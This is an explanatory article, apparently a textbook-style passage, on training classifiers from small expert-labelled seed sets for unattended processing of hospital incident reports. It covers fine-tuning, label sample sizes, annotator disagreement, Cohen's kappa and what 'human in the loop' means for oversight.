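# Training models on expert labels for unattended processing: error propagation, label bias and human oversight

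## From expert labels to unattended processing

A common way to classify a large collection of documents is to have experts label a small part of it, called the seed set, then train a language model on their labels and let the model label the rest. An expert label is the category or value that a qualified person assigns to an item under written instructions. In unattended processing, the model labels the remaining items without a person reviewing each one.

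Unattended processing is attractive because it saves time. In *A large-scale pipeline for LLM-assisted corpus annotation*, Morin and Marttinen Larsson (2026) needed 143,933 grammatical classifications of lines from historical English texts. They estimated that doing this by hand would take at least 400 hours. A model finished it in under 60 hours, for about $104.

Suppose a hospital network has 500,000 incident reports, the short accounts staff write when something goes wrong, and wants to know which incidents a medication error contributed to. *Structuring medication safety narratives*, a paper on annotating such reports, describes them as rich in causal detail but very hard to analyse in bulk because their length, style and terminology vary so much. At two minutes a report, one person would need nearly 17,000 hours to read them all. Instead, the network's experts label 1,600 randomly chosen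 reports, 600 to train a model and 1,000 kept out of training to test it. Medication errors contributed to the incidents in 10% of the reports, or 50,000, but nobody at the network knows this.

A Swedish project comes close to this. *Improving medication error classification using a reasoning large language model* (Krifors, Beskow and colleagues, 2026) uses 75,000 incident reports from the Västmanland region, where medication errors make up 5–6% of recorded incidents.

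### Codebook, sample and labels

Work starts with the codebook, the written definitions and rules by which experts assign labels. The hospital's codebook has to specify whether a dose given an hour late counts as an error, and how to label a bad reaction to a drug that staff prescribed and gave correctly. A typical entry has a name, a description and an example. *A Human-in-the-Loop Pipeline for Multi-Class SRL Classification* (Kissmehl, Viberg and colleagues, 2026) sorts the messages students send to chatbots into seven categories. Its entry for "help-seeking" covers messages that directly request a solution or explicit guidance on a task. The example is a message in which a student pasted in some code and asked what value it returns. A last category is for greetings, thanks and anything else that doesn't fit the other categories.

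The first draft of a codebook has gaps that show up when people use it. In *Guidelines for the Creation of an Annotated Corpus*, Boudoua, Guiffant and colleagues (2026) recommend having at least two experts label the same 40 to 50 texts without seeing each other's answers. The team then computes an agreement score, discusses the disagreements, rewrites unclear definitions and has the same experts label again. In their experience, two rounds are usually enough. They advise a kappa of at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They also recommend an "I don't know" label so that nobody has to force an ambiguous text into a category.

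The next step is to choose the sample. A random draw gives every report the same chance of selection, so the sample should resemble the whole. In a random sample of 1,600 reports, the network can expect about 160 with a medication error, and 95 out of 100 such samples would contain between roughly 136 and 184. Some projects choose differently. Kissmehl and colleagues had experts label the messages their model was least certain about, fifty at a time, up to a maximum of 200.

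The experts then label the sample and settle their differences by discussion, by majority or by asking a senior colleague. The result is the reference label, which counts as correct when someone scores the model (many papers call it the gold label). In Västmanland, more than 500 people had classified the original reports, with considerable inconsistency, so pharmacists reclassified 2,434 of them and discussed the disputed ones until they agreed.

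### Two kinds of model, and how they train

The network can choose between an encoder model and a generative language model. Both start with pre-training, in which a developer trains the model to predict missing words in an enormous body of ordinary text. This stage needs no expert labels because the original text contains the missing words.

An encoder model turns a text into numbers from which a classifier can predict a label. The best known, BERT, dates from 2018. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes its pre-training as a fill-in-the-blank exercise. The procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in a passage and hides most of them. For each token picked, the model uses the words on both sides to assign a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the roughly 100 million numbers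 that determine its output, to make the right token more probable. BERT's training went through about 3.3 billion words about forty times. The trained model represents each token by 768 numbers that depend on the context, so "drip" gets different numbers in a ward report than in a plumbing manual.

A generative language model, the kind behind ChatGPT, writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token from the ones before it.

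Fine-tuning is further training of a pre-trained model on labelled examples of one task. If the model is an encoder, the developer adds a small classifier on top. For each report, the model outputs a probability for "yes, a medication error contributed" and for "no". The training program compares these with the expert's label, which is its only information about the correct answer, and computes a penalty, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that label. If the expert said yes and the model gave yes a probability of 0.2, the penalty is 1.61; at 0.9 it is 0.11. The program adjusts the weights to lower the average penalty, making several passes through the 600 reports. (Kissmehl and colleagues made five through their own data.)

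Developers can also fine-tune generative models, but many projects only prompt them, putting the codebook and some examples in the instructions and leaving the weights unchanged. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, attributes the popularity of these models to their general abilities and simple prompt-and-response interface. Morin and Marttinen Larsson prompted GPT-5, and Krifors and colleagues prompted o4-mini, both OpenAI models. Both projects still relied on expert labels. The Swedish team used them to design and test the prompt, and the linguists checked their prompts against lines they had labelled by hand.

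There is a good case for using an encoder when the set of labels is fixed. *NeoMME* (2026) cites a comparison of encoders and generative models matched for shape, data and training recipe, in which the encoders were better at classification and the generative models at producing text. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) also says that encoders give steadier predictions and need less computing power. But the generative models that people prompt in practice can be a thousand times bigger than a typical encoder, a difference that the matched comparison excludes.

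### Testing, handing over, monitoring

A model can do well on its training examples by memorising them, so it is tested on a held-out set of labelled items that were not used in training. The network runs its model on the 1,000 reports it kept back and calculates the accuracy, which is the proportion of outputs that match the reference label. Accuracy is not enough on its own when one answer is rare, because a model that answered "no" for every report would still match the experts on about 900 of the 1,000. Two further measures are precision, the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right, and recall, the share of the true "yes" reports that the model finds.

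In Västmanland, two pharmacists independently classified 200 further reports, and the model's answer matched theirs on 192, or 96%. Morin and Marttinen Larsson decided beforehand to go ahead only if accuracy exceeded 95%. They tested each of their two prompts on three random samples of 100 lines, and every sample reached at least 98%. Good scores on public benchmarks do not replace this step. Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) argue in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* that social scientists must validate the particular measure they compute, whatever model they choose.

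Once the model passes, the network uses a script to feed it the remaining 498,400 reports in batches and store its answers. The experts go back to their other work.

The only work left for people is monitoring, which usually means checking a random sample of the unattended output by hand (an audit sample). The two linguists checked 1,454 lines from their first task and 1,428 from their second, spread across decades and genres, and found about 99% correct in both. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has a more demanding list for systems that make decisions about individuals. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) includes a defined sampling rate, with 10% as its example, and operators who can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. At 10%, the hospital network would have to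 read nearly 50,000 reports, about thirty times the size of its seed set.

### Where the people are

A person can label the data used to train such a system, approve each output before it takes effect, watch the system run with the power to stop it, or have no involvement.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish approving outputs from watching them by what happens if the person does nothing. Someone who approves outputs is a "gate", because no output takes effect until they act. Someone who watches is a "switch", because the outputs continue without them, though they can redirect or block them. A reviewer who reads the logs once a week can change how the system behaves the following week but not the outputs already released, and a labeller's work ends before the system produces any output.

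People use the phrase "human in the loop" for human involvement in either training or deployment. Baum and Laux find it applied both to an annotator who labels training examples and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues (2024), in *Hands-On Tutorial*, call a human in the loop essential for data labelling. Kissmehl and colleagues use the phrase in their title for a pipeline in which people label and relabel training data. *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces narrower definitions from an EU expert group, which reserve "in the loop" for the ability to intervene in every decision cycle and place intervention during design under "on the loop".

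This matters because people take the phrase to promise supervision. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, accept that repeated labelling and retraining form a genuine loop, but point out that nobody designed such loops to provide oversight. They advise readers who see the phrase to ask whether the person acts during training or during use. The EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) defines human oversight as active involvement in monitoring a system and evaluating its decisions, with the ability to intervene. A pharmacist who labelled 600 reports last spring does none of this when the model processes its 312,004th report.

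The hospital's pipeline starts with experts labelling data and moves towards unattended processing. In between, there may be a stage in which staff approve each label the model suggests while they get used to it. This stage carries some risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion without enough checking. Practitioners describe this path as natural. An interviewee from the energy industry in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) wanted humans in the loop at the start and then, as confidence grew, to "incrementally release the human".

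### The argument for relying on the output

By the end of this process, no expert has seen 498,400 of the 500,000 answers. The argument for relying on these unseen answers has five premises, which follow the order of the work.

1. **A small seed set is enough to teach the judgement.** The hospital's 600 training reports, of which about 60 involve a medication error, convey what the experts mean by one. Pre-training makes this plausible: according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an encoder that has been through it typically needs only a few thousand examples of a new task.
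2. **The expert labels are right and mean one thing.** Any of the network's experts, reading the same report under the same codebook, would give the same answer to the same question, and the answer would be correct.
3. **Training passes on the judgement and not the mistakes.** Experts slip, and some of their slips may follow a pattern, which is label bias. The premise is that there is no error propagation, meaning that errors in the training labels do not reappear in the model's output.
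4. **Testing reveals the errors that remain.** If the model still goes wrong, the 1,000 held-out reports will show how often, and on what.
5. **The remaining data resemble the seed set, and people notice when they stop doing so.** A new reporting form or a new drug could make later reports unlike the ones the experts labelled, a change that goes by the name of distribution shift. Monitoring would pick it up.

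The output therefore carries the experts' authority. A manager who reads that medication errors contributed to a tenth of all incidents can treat the figure as if pharmacists had read every report. Krifors and colleagues draw this kind of conclusion from their 200 test cases, calling the model's performance expert-level. Their set-up produces six classifications of each report, and they propose that in live use staff can trust the answer without further intervention when at least five of the six agree.

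## How a few hundred labels can train a model

Pre-training teaches a model most of the English and pharmacology it needs, so the labels on the six hundred reports mainly have to teach it the hospital's definition of a medication error. Six hundred reports would be far too few to teach it all three.

Pre-training helps most when two reports describe the same event in different words. For example, one nurse writes "overdose" and another "gave ten times the charted amount". These phrases have no words in common, so a classifier that only counts words needs labelled examples of both. An encoder is pre-trained on billions of words, in which such phrases occur in similar contexts, so it tends to turn them into similar numbers. A label on the first report therefore also changes the model's output for the second.

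Finetuned language models can need far fewer labels than earlier systems. *Human level information extraction from clinical reports with finetuned language models* (Liu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier system for breast pathology that needed over 6,000 labelled reports to extract every item correctly from 90% of reports. The paper's own model reached 91.5% after training on 391 reports. The two teams worked with different reports, so the comparison is rough.

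### Training an encoder

The small classifier on top of the encoder, called the classification layer, multiplies each of a report's 768 numbers by a weight and sums the results, once for "yes" and once for "no". This gives two scores, *a* and *b*, which a standard formula converts into probabilities:

*p*(yes) = exp(*a*) / (exp(*a*) + exp(*b*))

Scores of −0.7 for yes and 0.7 for no give "yes" a probability of about 0.2. The average of the penalty −ln *p* over all *N* training reports is the cross-entropy:

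*L* = −(1/*N*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the expert's label for report *i*. The training program calculates how *L* would change if each weight rose slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers *L*. For a single report, the slope of *L* with respect to the score of the expert's label is *p* − 1. That is −0.8 when *p* is 0.2 and −0.1 when *p* is 0.9, so the reports where the model gave the expert's label the lowest probability have the most influence on the weights.

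With two labels, the classification layer has just 1,538 weights, the only ones that start from random values. The encoder's weights start at their pre-trained values and need only small changes.

Some projects don't change the encoder. In *Determinants of Training Corpus Size for Clinical Text Classification*, Chaturvedi, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) fed the numbers BERT produces into a random forest, a large collection of decision trees that vote on the answer. In their trials, this worked better than training BERT's final layer.

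### Turning labels into pairs

Contrastive training compares labelled reports in pairs, so a few labels provide many training examples. SetFit, a method from 2022, works this way. Suppose experts have labelled 16 reports, eight "yes" and eight "no". These make 120 pairs, 56 with matching labels and 64 with different ones. SetFit first adjusts the encoder so that the numbers for reports with the same label move closer together and the numbers for reports with different labels move apart. It then fits a simple classifier to the 16 adjusted sets of numbers.

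*n* labels make *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 600 labels would make 179,700, but the pairs contain no more expert judgement than the labels do. Each of the 16 reports appears in 15 pairs, so one wrong label makes all 15 of those pairs wrong.

Vajjala and Shimangaud (2025), in *Text Classification in the LLM Era*, found SetFit impractical to train on some datasets with more than ten categories. They switched to FastFit, a related method designed for many categories, and gave it ten examples per category. When sorting Bible sentences into six topics, FastFit trained on 60 examples did slightly better than ordinary classifiers trained on all 860. On tweets labelled as positive, negative or neutral, FastFit did not help.

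### Adapting a generative model

Adjusting every weight of a generative model takes far more computing power than most hospitals have. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains only a small addition to them.

A generative model stores its weights in large tables. A table *W* with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million of them. LoRA adds two narrow tables, *B* with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and *A* with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product, *BA*, is the same size as *W*, and the model uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W* (usually with a scaling factor on *BA*). Together, *A* and *B* hold 131,072 numbers, under 1% of the number in *W*. The 16 is the rank, and a higher rank allows more complicated changes. *B* starts as all zeros, so at first the model behaves exactly as it did before.

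To train the model, the developer rewrites each expert label as a short text, such as "medication error: yes". The program raises the probability of each token in that text, using the same −ln *p* penalty as before. Unlike an encoder, a generative model can write something that matches none of the labels (Huynh and Pham, 2026, *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*), so the developer needs a script that reads each answer and catches the unusable ones.

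### How many labels are enough

Chaturvedi and colleagues took hospital discharge notes from a public American database, picked ten diagnoses at random and trained a separate yes/no classifier for each, using between 100 and 10,000 notes. They repeated each training run with ten different random samples and tested the classifiers on 5,000 other notes. All ten classifiers reached at least 95% of their 10,000-note performance when trained on 600 notes, but they often fell short of that with 100 to 300.

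This is encouraging for the hospital network, whose training set is the same size, but the study's labels were diagnosis codes already in the patients' records, not labels assigned by experts who had read the notes. Diagnoses also tend to come with telltale words. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that "diabetes", "metformin" and "dm" already ranked at the top for diabetes with 1,000 notes, and that more data mainly helped to discount irrelevant words. Medication errors may have fewer such words. A model that reaches 95% of the performance it would have with 10,000 labels will also still perform poorly if 10,000 labels would give a poor result.

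Liu and colleagues built Strata, a software library that fine-tunes a generative model with LoRA on labels people made by reading reports, then runs it over the rest of a hospital's archive. They tested it on four sets of reports. Medical students trained by senior doctors labelled three sets, and a haematologist labelled the fourth. A second person also labelled the test reports, and the two labellers agreed on every item in 76% to 86% of those reports. Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, matched that level of agreement after training on 100 breast pathology reports, 95 kidney pathology reports, 43 prostate MRI reports and 72 bone marrow reports. These were the smallest training sets the team tried, except for the kidney reports.

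The team also used between 71 and 293 labelled reports per set, not included in these numbers, to develop its prompts and choose the training settings. One setting, the learning rate, controls how far the weights move at each step. Average accuracy was 89% at the best learning rate and 5% at ten times that rate.

The comparison with a human also favours the model somewhat. The second annotators labelled only test reports, so the training labels presumably came from the first annotators, whose answers also counted as correct in the test. The model could learn the first annotators' habits from the training reports, while the second annotators had only the instructions. Liu and colleagues reviewed the disagreements between the first and second annotators and attributed about half to human error, such as confusing left and right in kidney reports, and most of the rest to ambiguous reports.

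The number of categories also matters. In *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026) measured how many labels a trained model needs to overtake Jev, a commercial model that gives a probability for each option on a list and needs no training on the task. They trained DeBERTa, an encoder, and fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a small generative model, with a memory-saving form of LoRA.

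| Task | Categories | Labels the encoder needed | Labels LoRA needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 3 | 100–250 | 100 or fewer |
| Financial sentiment | 3 | 250–500 | 100 or fewer |
| Types of question | 6 | 1,000–2,500 | 500–2,500 |
| User requests (HWU64) | 64 | 2,500–5,000 | 500–2,500 |
| User requests (CLINC150) | 150 | not clearly ahead with 14,939 | 500–2,500, by a hair |

With 150 categories, a sample of 100 labels left 50 categories with no examples, and the encoder scored 76 points below Jev. The generative model scored only 3 points below, probably because it could already interpret the category names. Iqbal and colleagues caution that Jev was also much more accurate on the user requests than on hate speech, which by itself would make Jev harder to beat on the requests.

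More labels don't always help. In *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (2026), which had a model sort pairs of policy texts into five categories, accuracy improved most with the first 50 labelled pairs and was still rising at 804. In *Train After You Measure* (2026), a small model trained to sort one person's emails improved by less than a point per 100 labels after the first 300, and then got worse.

For a yes/no question, 600 labels is a reasonable number, but only about 60 of the hospital's training reports involve a medication error. Those 60 have to cover wrong doses, wrong patients, missed doses and every other error in the codebook, so some kinds may appear once or never. The network can check whether 600 labels are enough by training on 150, 300 and 600 reports in turn and seeing whether the score on separate labelled reports is still rising.

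### Choosing what to label next

If the score is still climbing, the experts need to label more reports. They can choose these by uncertainty sampling, which picks the reports with the least certain predictions from the current model. For a yes/no question, these are the reports with a probability closest to 0.5. A report at 0.97 would probably improve the model little, while one at 0.54 may involve a distinction it hasn't yet learned. The experts label a batch of uncertain reports, the developer retrains the model, and the new model's probabilities determine the next batch. Kissmehl and colleagues chose their batches of student messages this way.

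The method has a blind spot, because it passes over reports on which the model is confident and wrong. It also fills the training set with difficult cases, so the network can't use those labels to estimate how common medication errors are or how accurate the model is. It needs a separate random sample for that. (Seed sets can be unrepresentative without anyone intending it. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, the labelled notes came from patients with a median age of 15 and the unlabelled ones from patients with a median age of 3.)

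### Thirty-three hours of medieval Latin

*Correction as Annotation* (Pizzorno, 2026) records in unusual detail how one expert trained a model. Pizzorno, a historian at Harvard, wanted to analyse the grammar of 160 inventories of household goods and other property, drawn up in Marseille between 1258 and 1446. The inventories contain 6,903 short sentences, mostly list entries, written in a mix of Latin and the local language, Occitan.

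Parsing Latin is harder than sorting reports into two groups. A parser has to tag each word as a noun, preposition and so on, then work out which other word it depends on and how. The labelled attachment score measures how often the parser gets both the other word and the relationship right. The best of five existing Latin parsers scored 0.62. Pizzorno started with a different one, trained mainly on the works of Thomas Aquinas. It scored 0.48 but was best at analysing the forms of words, which he had to correct first.

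In each round, Pizzorno drew about 200 sentences at random, keeping a fixed mix of short and long ones, and the current model analysed them. He corrected the word tags, then the sentence structure. He added the corrected sentences to all the earlier ones, trained a new model on the whole collection and tested it on 200 separate sentences.

| Round | Sentences corrected so far | Hours so far | Word tagging | Labelled attachment |
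|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 204 | 8.8 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 404 | 14.1 | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 604 | 18.3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 804 | 21.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 1,004 | 24.3 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 1,204 | 26.9 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 1,404 | 29.4 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 8 | 1,604 | 31.6 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 9 | 1,804 | 33.2 | 0.98 | 0.92 |

The work got faster as the models improved. In the first round, Pizzorno changed the structural analysis of 54% of the words and spent more than two and a half minutes on each sentence. By the last round, he changed 18% of the words and spent 30 seconds on each sentence. However, a person correcting a model's suggestions may accept some of its mistakes. He didn't use uncertainty sampling, but by the end it would have saved him little time, because halving the last batch would have saved 50 minutes.

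Word tagging was worse in the first three rounds than at the start, mainly because the new models mislabelled prepositions. The Aquinas parser had tagged 98% of prepositions correctly. The first new model tagged 11% correctly and the next two 4%, labelling common words such as *de* and *in* as conjunctions or numerals. Prepositions make up only 108 of the 1,441 words and punctuation marks in the test sentences, but they account for about 85% of the drop in accuracy by round two.

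Pizzorno concludes that the model mislabelled prepositions because its training sample was too small and lopsided. The inventories consist largely of nouns and numbers, and after training on only about 1,300 words from them, the model assigned probabilities to small grammatical words badly. He ruled out scarcity and labelling errors, since prepositions made up 9% of the first training batch and he had labelled them correctly and consistently. By round six, the model was tagging 97% of prepositions correctly. A model can therefore make systematic errors that appear nowhere in its training labels because it has too few labels to learn from.

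Pizzorno trained each model from scratch, so nothing the Aquinas parser had learned about prepositions carried over. He did supply numerical representations of words, computed from the inventories. A fine-tuned encoder keeps what it learned in pre-training and might avoid such a dip. He suggests trying one of the existing Latin encoders. He also rebuilt the word representations just before rounds six and eight, when the scores jumped. He doubts that this was the main cause of the jumps but can't rule out that it contributed.

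The final score of 0.92 depends on the judgement of one annotator, Pizzorno, and nobody knows how often another Latinist would have agreed with him. He was consistent: when the same sequence of words came up in different rounds, he analysed it the same way more than 99% of the time. But he estimates that a second expert might reasonably have decided about a third of the final model's errors differently. The test sentences were produced in a similar way to the training sentences. A parser first analysed their structure and a person corrected it, so any parser mistakes the person missed would count as correct answers.

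Pizzorno also corrected 26% of his collection, whereas the hospital's experts would label 0.3% of theirs. And the inventories are very repetitive, with ten sentence patterns covering 44% of them. He found that his corrections taught the model recurring constructions much better than individual words, since knowing that *sendar* is a silk fabric helps only with that word. Of 69 word forms for which the first model gave the wrong dictionary form, 51 were still wrong after nine rounds.

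### When a prompt is enough

The hospital's 600 training labels are worth making only if the trained model beats a large generative model that follows a prompt. For several years, trained models usually did. *Comparing Specialised Small and General Large Language Models on Text Classification* (2024) found that the specialised models needed around 100 labels to match the general ones. Vajjala and Shimangaud compared the two approaches on 32 datasets in eight languages. They found that GPT-4 with a prompt did better on sentiment than a classifier trained on all the labelled data, but the trained classifier did better on the other three tasks, especially those with many categories. On the Strata reports, GPT-4 got everything right in 86% of cases on average, compared with 90% for the fine-tuned Llama and 82% for the second annotator.

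Results with newer models are mixed. On a political science task in *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026), three fine-tuned models scored between 73% and 80%, while the best prompted model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 66%. Huynh and Pham found the opposite when identifying posts from an anxiety forum. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall. A leading commercial model given only a prompt scored 0.846, and an encoder trained on 29,558 posts scored 0.831. In *Decoding Complications*, GPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 96.5% on 300 entries from a stroke registry, judged against answers agreed by two clinicians. The researchers had not trained it for the task, but they had revised its prompt using entries with known answers.

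The clearest evidence on when a prompt is enough comes from *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?* (Šuppa and Kopčan, 2026). It took 46 test sets from published papers and replaced each paper's own method with Jev, which was given the paper's definitions and no examples. Jev did at least as well as the original method on 12 test sets. These included all eight where the original method had not been trained on the paper's labelled data, but only four of the 38 where it had. Jev did best on single judgements with self-explanatory labels, such as whether a statement is true.

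Šuppa and Kopčan most often attributed Jev's shortfalls to conventions that the annotators followed but the label names didn't convey. In one hate speech dataset, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts promoting hate groups or the superiority of the author's own group. Jev applied the label literally, to 85 posts, while the annotators had applied it to 150. Writing such conventions into the questions improved results by only 2.5 points on average, so they may not fully explain the shortfalls. Training on examples helped far more. With 500 training labels, plus others for choosing the settings, LoRA closed 97% of the typical gap between Jev and the published method, and encoders closed 59%.

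The hospital network's question is fairly plain, and its codebook fits in a prompt. The Swedish team reached 96% agreement with pharmacists by prompting alone, which suggests that the network should try prompting first. An encoder would still be cheaper to run over half a million reports, by a factor of ten to a hundred according to *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*. With prompting, the network could skip most of its 600 training labels, but it would still need the 1,000 test labels to find out whether its experts follow rules they forgot to write down.

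## What an expert label measures

The hospital network's plan treats its experts' labels as correct, which assumes that any of its pharmacists would label a given report the same way. Medical experts often disagree. HealthBench, a large dataset for evaluating medical AI, includes physicians' judgments of whether AI-written answers to health questions meet particular criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 29,511 cases judged by at least two physicians and found disagreement in 22.5% of them.

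### A label as a measurement

A thermometer reading combines the true temperature with some error, and a label works the same way. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, borrow this idea from psychology and survey research. They describe the label that expert *i* gives to item *j* on occasion *t* as

*Y*ᵢⱼₜ = *μ*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ + *ρ*ᵢ + *σ*ᵢⱼₜ

Here *μ*ⱼ is the item's true label, and *β*ⱼ is the effect of a difficult item on everyone who reads it. *ρ*ᵢ represents the expert's lasting tendencies, such as strictness or a gap in knowledge, and *σ*ᵢⱼₜ is the effect of circumstances such as tiredness. These effects can't be added directly to a categorical label such as "yes", so for categories Chew and colleagues treat the sum as a score that a formula converts into the probability of a correct label.

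The equation assumes that each item has one true label. But two people may permanently disagree about whether a remark is offensive without either making a mistake. For such questions, Chew and colleagues replace *μ*ⱼ with *μ*ⱼ + *δ*ᵢⱼ, where *δ*ᵢⱼ is the gap between expert *i*'s own reading of the item and the shared one.

The researchers tried the framework on 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their choices. Two months later, the same four judged whether each explanation made sense. The odds that a label differed from the consensus were nine times as high for pairs where they accepted more than one label, though this link is partly true by definition. The researchers then counted a label as wrong only if the person who gave it later rejected their own explanation.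 By that measure, whether a label was wrong depended heavily on the annotator and hardly at all on the pair.

Chew and colleagues' figures give mixed support to their conclusion that the disagreement mostly reflects stable personal interpretations. When the annotators judged each other's labels, the largest part of the variance, 1.16, came from some annotators being stricter than others. Differences between items contributed 0.94, and the tendency of particular annotators to side with each other contributed only 0.23. All of these estimates are rough because there were only four annotators.

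### Five causes of a disputed label

Two pharmacists can disagree about a report for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Cause | Example from the hospital | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A patient got 50 mg instead of 5 mg but came to no harm. A tired pharmacist sees "no harm" and clicks "no". | Shorter sessions, a second reader |
| Drift over time | A patient fell after taking a sleeping tablet at the highest permitted dose. A pharmacist answers "no" in week one, but "yes" to a nearly identical report in week six. | Mixing the order of reports, relabelling early ones |
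| Difference of judgement | A patient on warfarin bled after a doctor added an antibiotic that interacts with it. One pharmacist considers this an error and another an acceptable risk. | Discussion, then a rule or a record of both views |
| Ambiguous item | "Patient drowsy after evening medicines. Doctor informed." The report doesn't give the dose. | The patient's chart, or an "I don't know" label |
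| Faulty codebook | A nurse noticed the wrong drug in a syringe and threw it away. The codebook has no rule for errors that never reach the patient. | A new rule, then relabelling |

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people who had worked on annotation projects. It warns against treating every disagreement as carelessness, and cites managers who rejected many annotators' work and refused to pay them when the instructions or the data were probably to blame. If the hospital's pharmacists disagree because a report leaves out the dose, retraining them would not help.

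Asking each pharmacist to label some reports twice, a few weeks apart, helps to separate the causes. A slip rarely happens twice on the same report, whereas a difference of judgement persists because both pharmacists repeat their earlier answers. Drift appears as changes mostly in one direction. Teams seldom make this check. One person interviewed by Harvey and colleagues was not aware of it ever being done, and the paper cites a count of 56 papers that report it, out of more than 80,000 in an archive of research on language technology.

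The HealthBench data suggest that missing information is worth tackling first. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was vaguely worded. They disagreed in 13.4% of cases where the medicine was uncertain and 13.2% of cases with neither problem. Lasting differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, so replacing the harshest and most lenient ones would have changed little. But missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas couldn't tell how much of the remaining variation came from slips and how much from differences in judgement.

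### Cohen's kappa

The usual measure of agreement between two people is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

*p*ₒ is the share of items on which they agree. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if each kept using the labels at the same rates but without regard to the items. Suppose two of the hospital's pharmacists label the 1,000 test reports independently:

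| | Second pharmacist: yes | Second pharmacist: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pharmacist: yes | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| First pharmacist: no | 30 | 870 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The pharmacists agree on 940 reports, so *p*ₒ is 0.94. Each says "yes" to 10% of reports, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.12 / 0.18, or 0.67. That meets the 0.6 threshold for acceptable agreement in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), but not the 0.8 that Boudoua and colleagues advise. To reach 0.8, the pharmacists could disagree on at most 36 reports instead of 60. Despite agreeing on 94% of all reports, they agree on only 70 of the 130 that matter, which are those that at least one of them labelled "yes".

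Kappa depends heavily on how common each label is. If each pharmacist had said "yes" to half the reports, the same 94% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.88. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) includes four studies in which fewer than 14% of labels were positive. The coders agreed more than 85% of the time but scored below 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure. They were untrained, which may also have lowered their scores.

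Where annotators disagree can show which categories need clearer rules. In *Beyond the Keyword* (2026), two annotators sorted 1,000 Arabic posts about anxiety and agreed on 51.1% of them, with a kappa of 0.378. The three most frequent confusions all involved the category for posts that fit nowhere else. Among the 513 posts that neither annotator put in that category, kappa was 0.514. So that category needs a clearer boundary, but the boundaries between the other categories need work too.

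### Agreement and correctness

A codebook that said "answer yes if the report names a drug" would produce almost perfect agreement and useless labels. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) that annotators can agree perfectly while sharing a misconception. If all of the hospital's pharmacists learned to regard missed doses as a nursing matter, they would agree on those reports and all be wrong. (Agreement also rises when annotators see the same suggested label from a model.)

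An expert who labels consistently may still disagree with other experts. Pizzorno was highly consistent, but still expected another Latinist to dispute some of his decisions. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), annotators who scored a question a second time, knowingly or not, gave the same score 82% of the time. Different annotators agreed fairly well on whether an answer was complete (kappa 0.63), but much less on its relevance, structure and scope (kappa 0.12 to 0.27).

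### Eleven intensive-care consultants

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens to such differences when each expert trains a model. It cites earlier work in which clinical annotators looking for pneumonia in chest X-ray reports, a task much like the hospital's, agreed with a kappa of only 0.085.

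Eleven intensive-care consultants at a Glasgow hospital graded the same 60 patient records on a scale from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable circulation). Each record contained six values from one hour: the doses of two drugs that support blood pressure, the oxygen supplied, the oxygen in the blood, the blood pressure and the heart rate. The researchers trained a separate random forest on each consultant's grades and ran all eleven on 2,600 records from a hospital in Bern. Half of these records covered a patient's last hour before leaving intensive care alive, and the rest covered the last hour before death.

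The models agreed only weakly. Kappa for each pair ranged from −0.01 to 0.48 and averaged 0.255. Agreement was slightly better on patients who died than on those who were discharged alive. Other kinds of model gave similar results.

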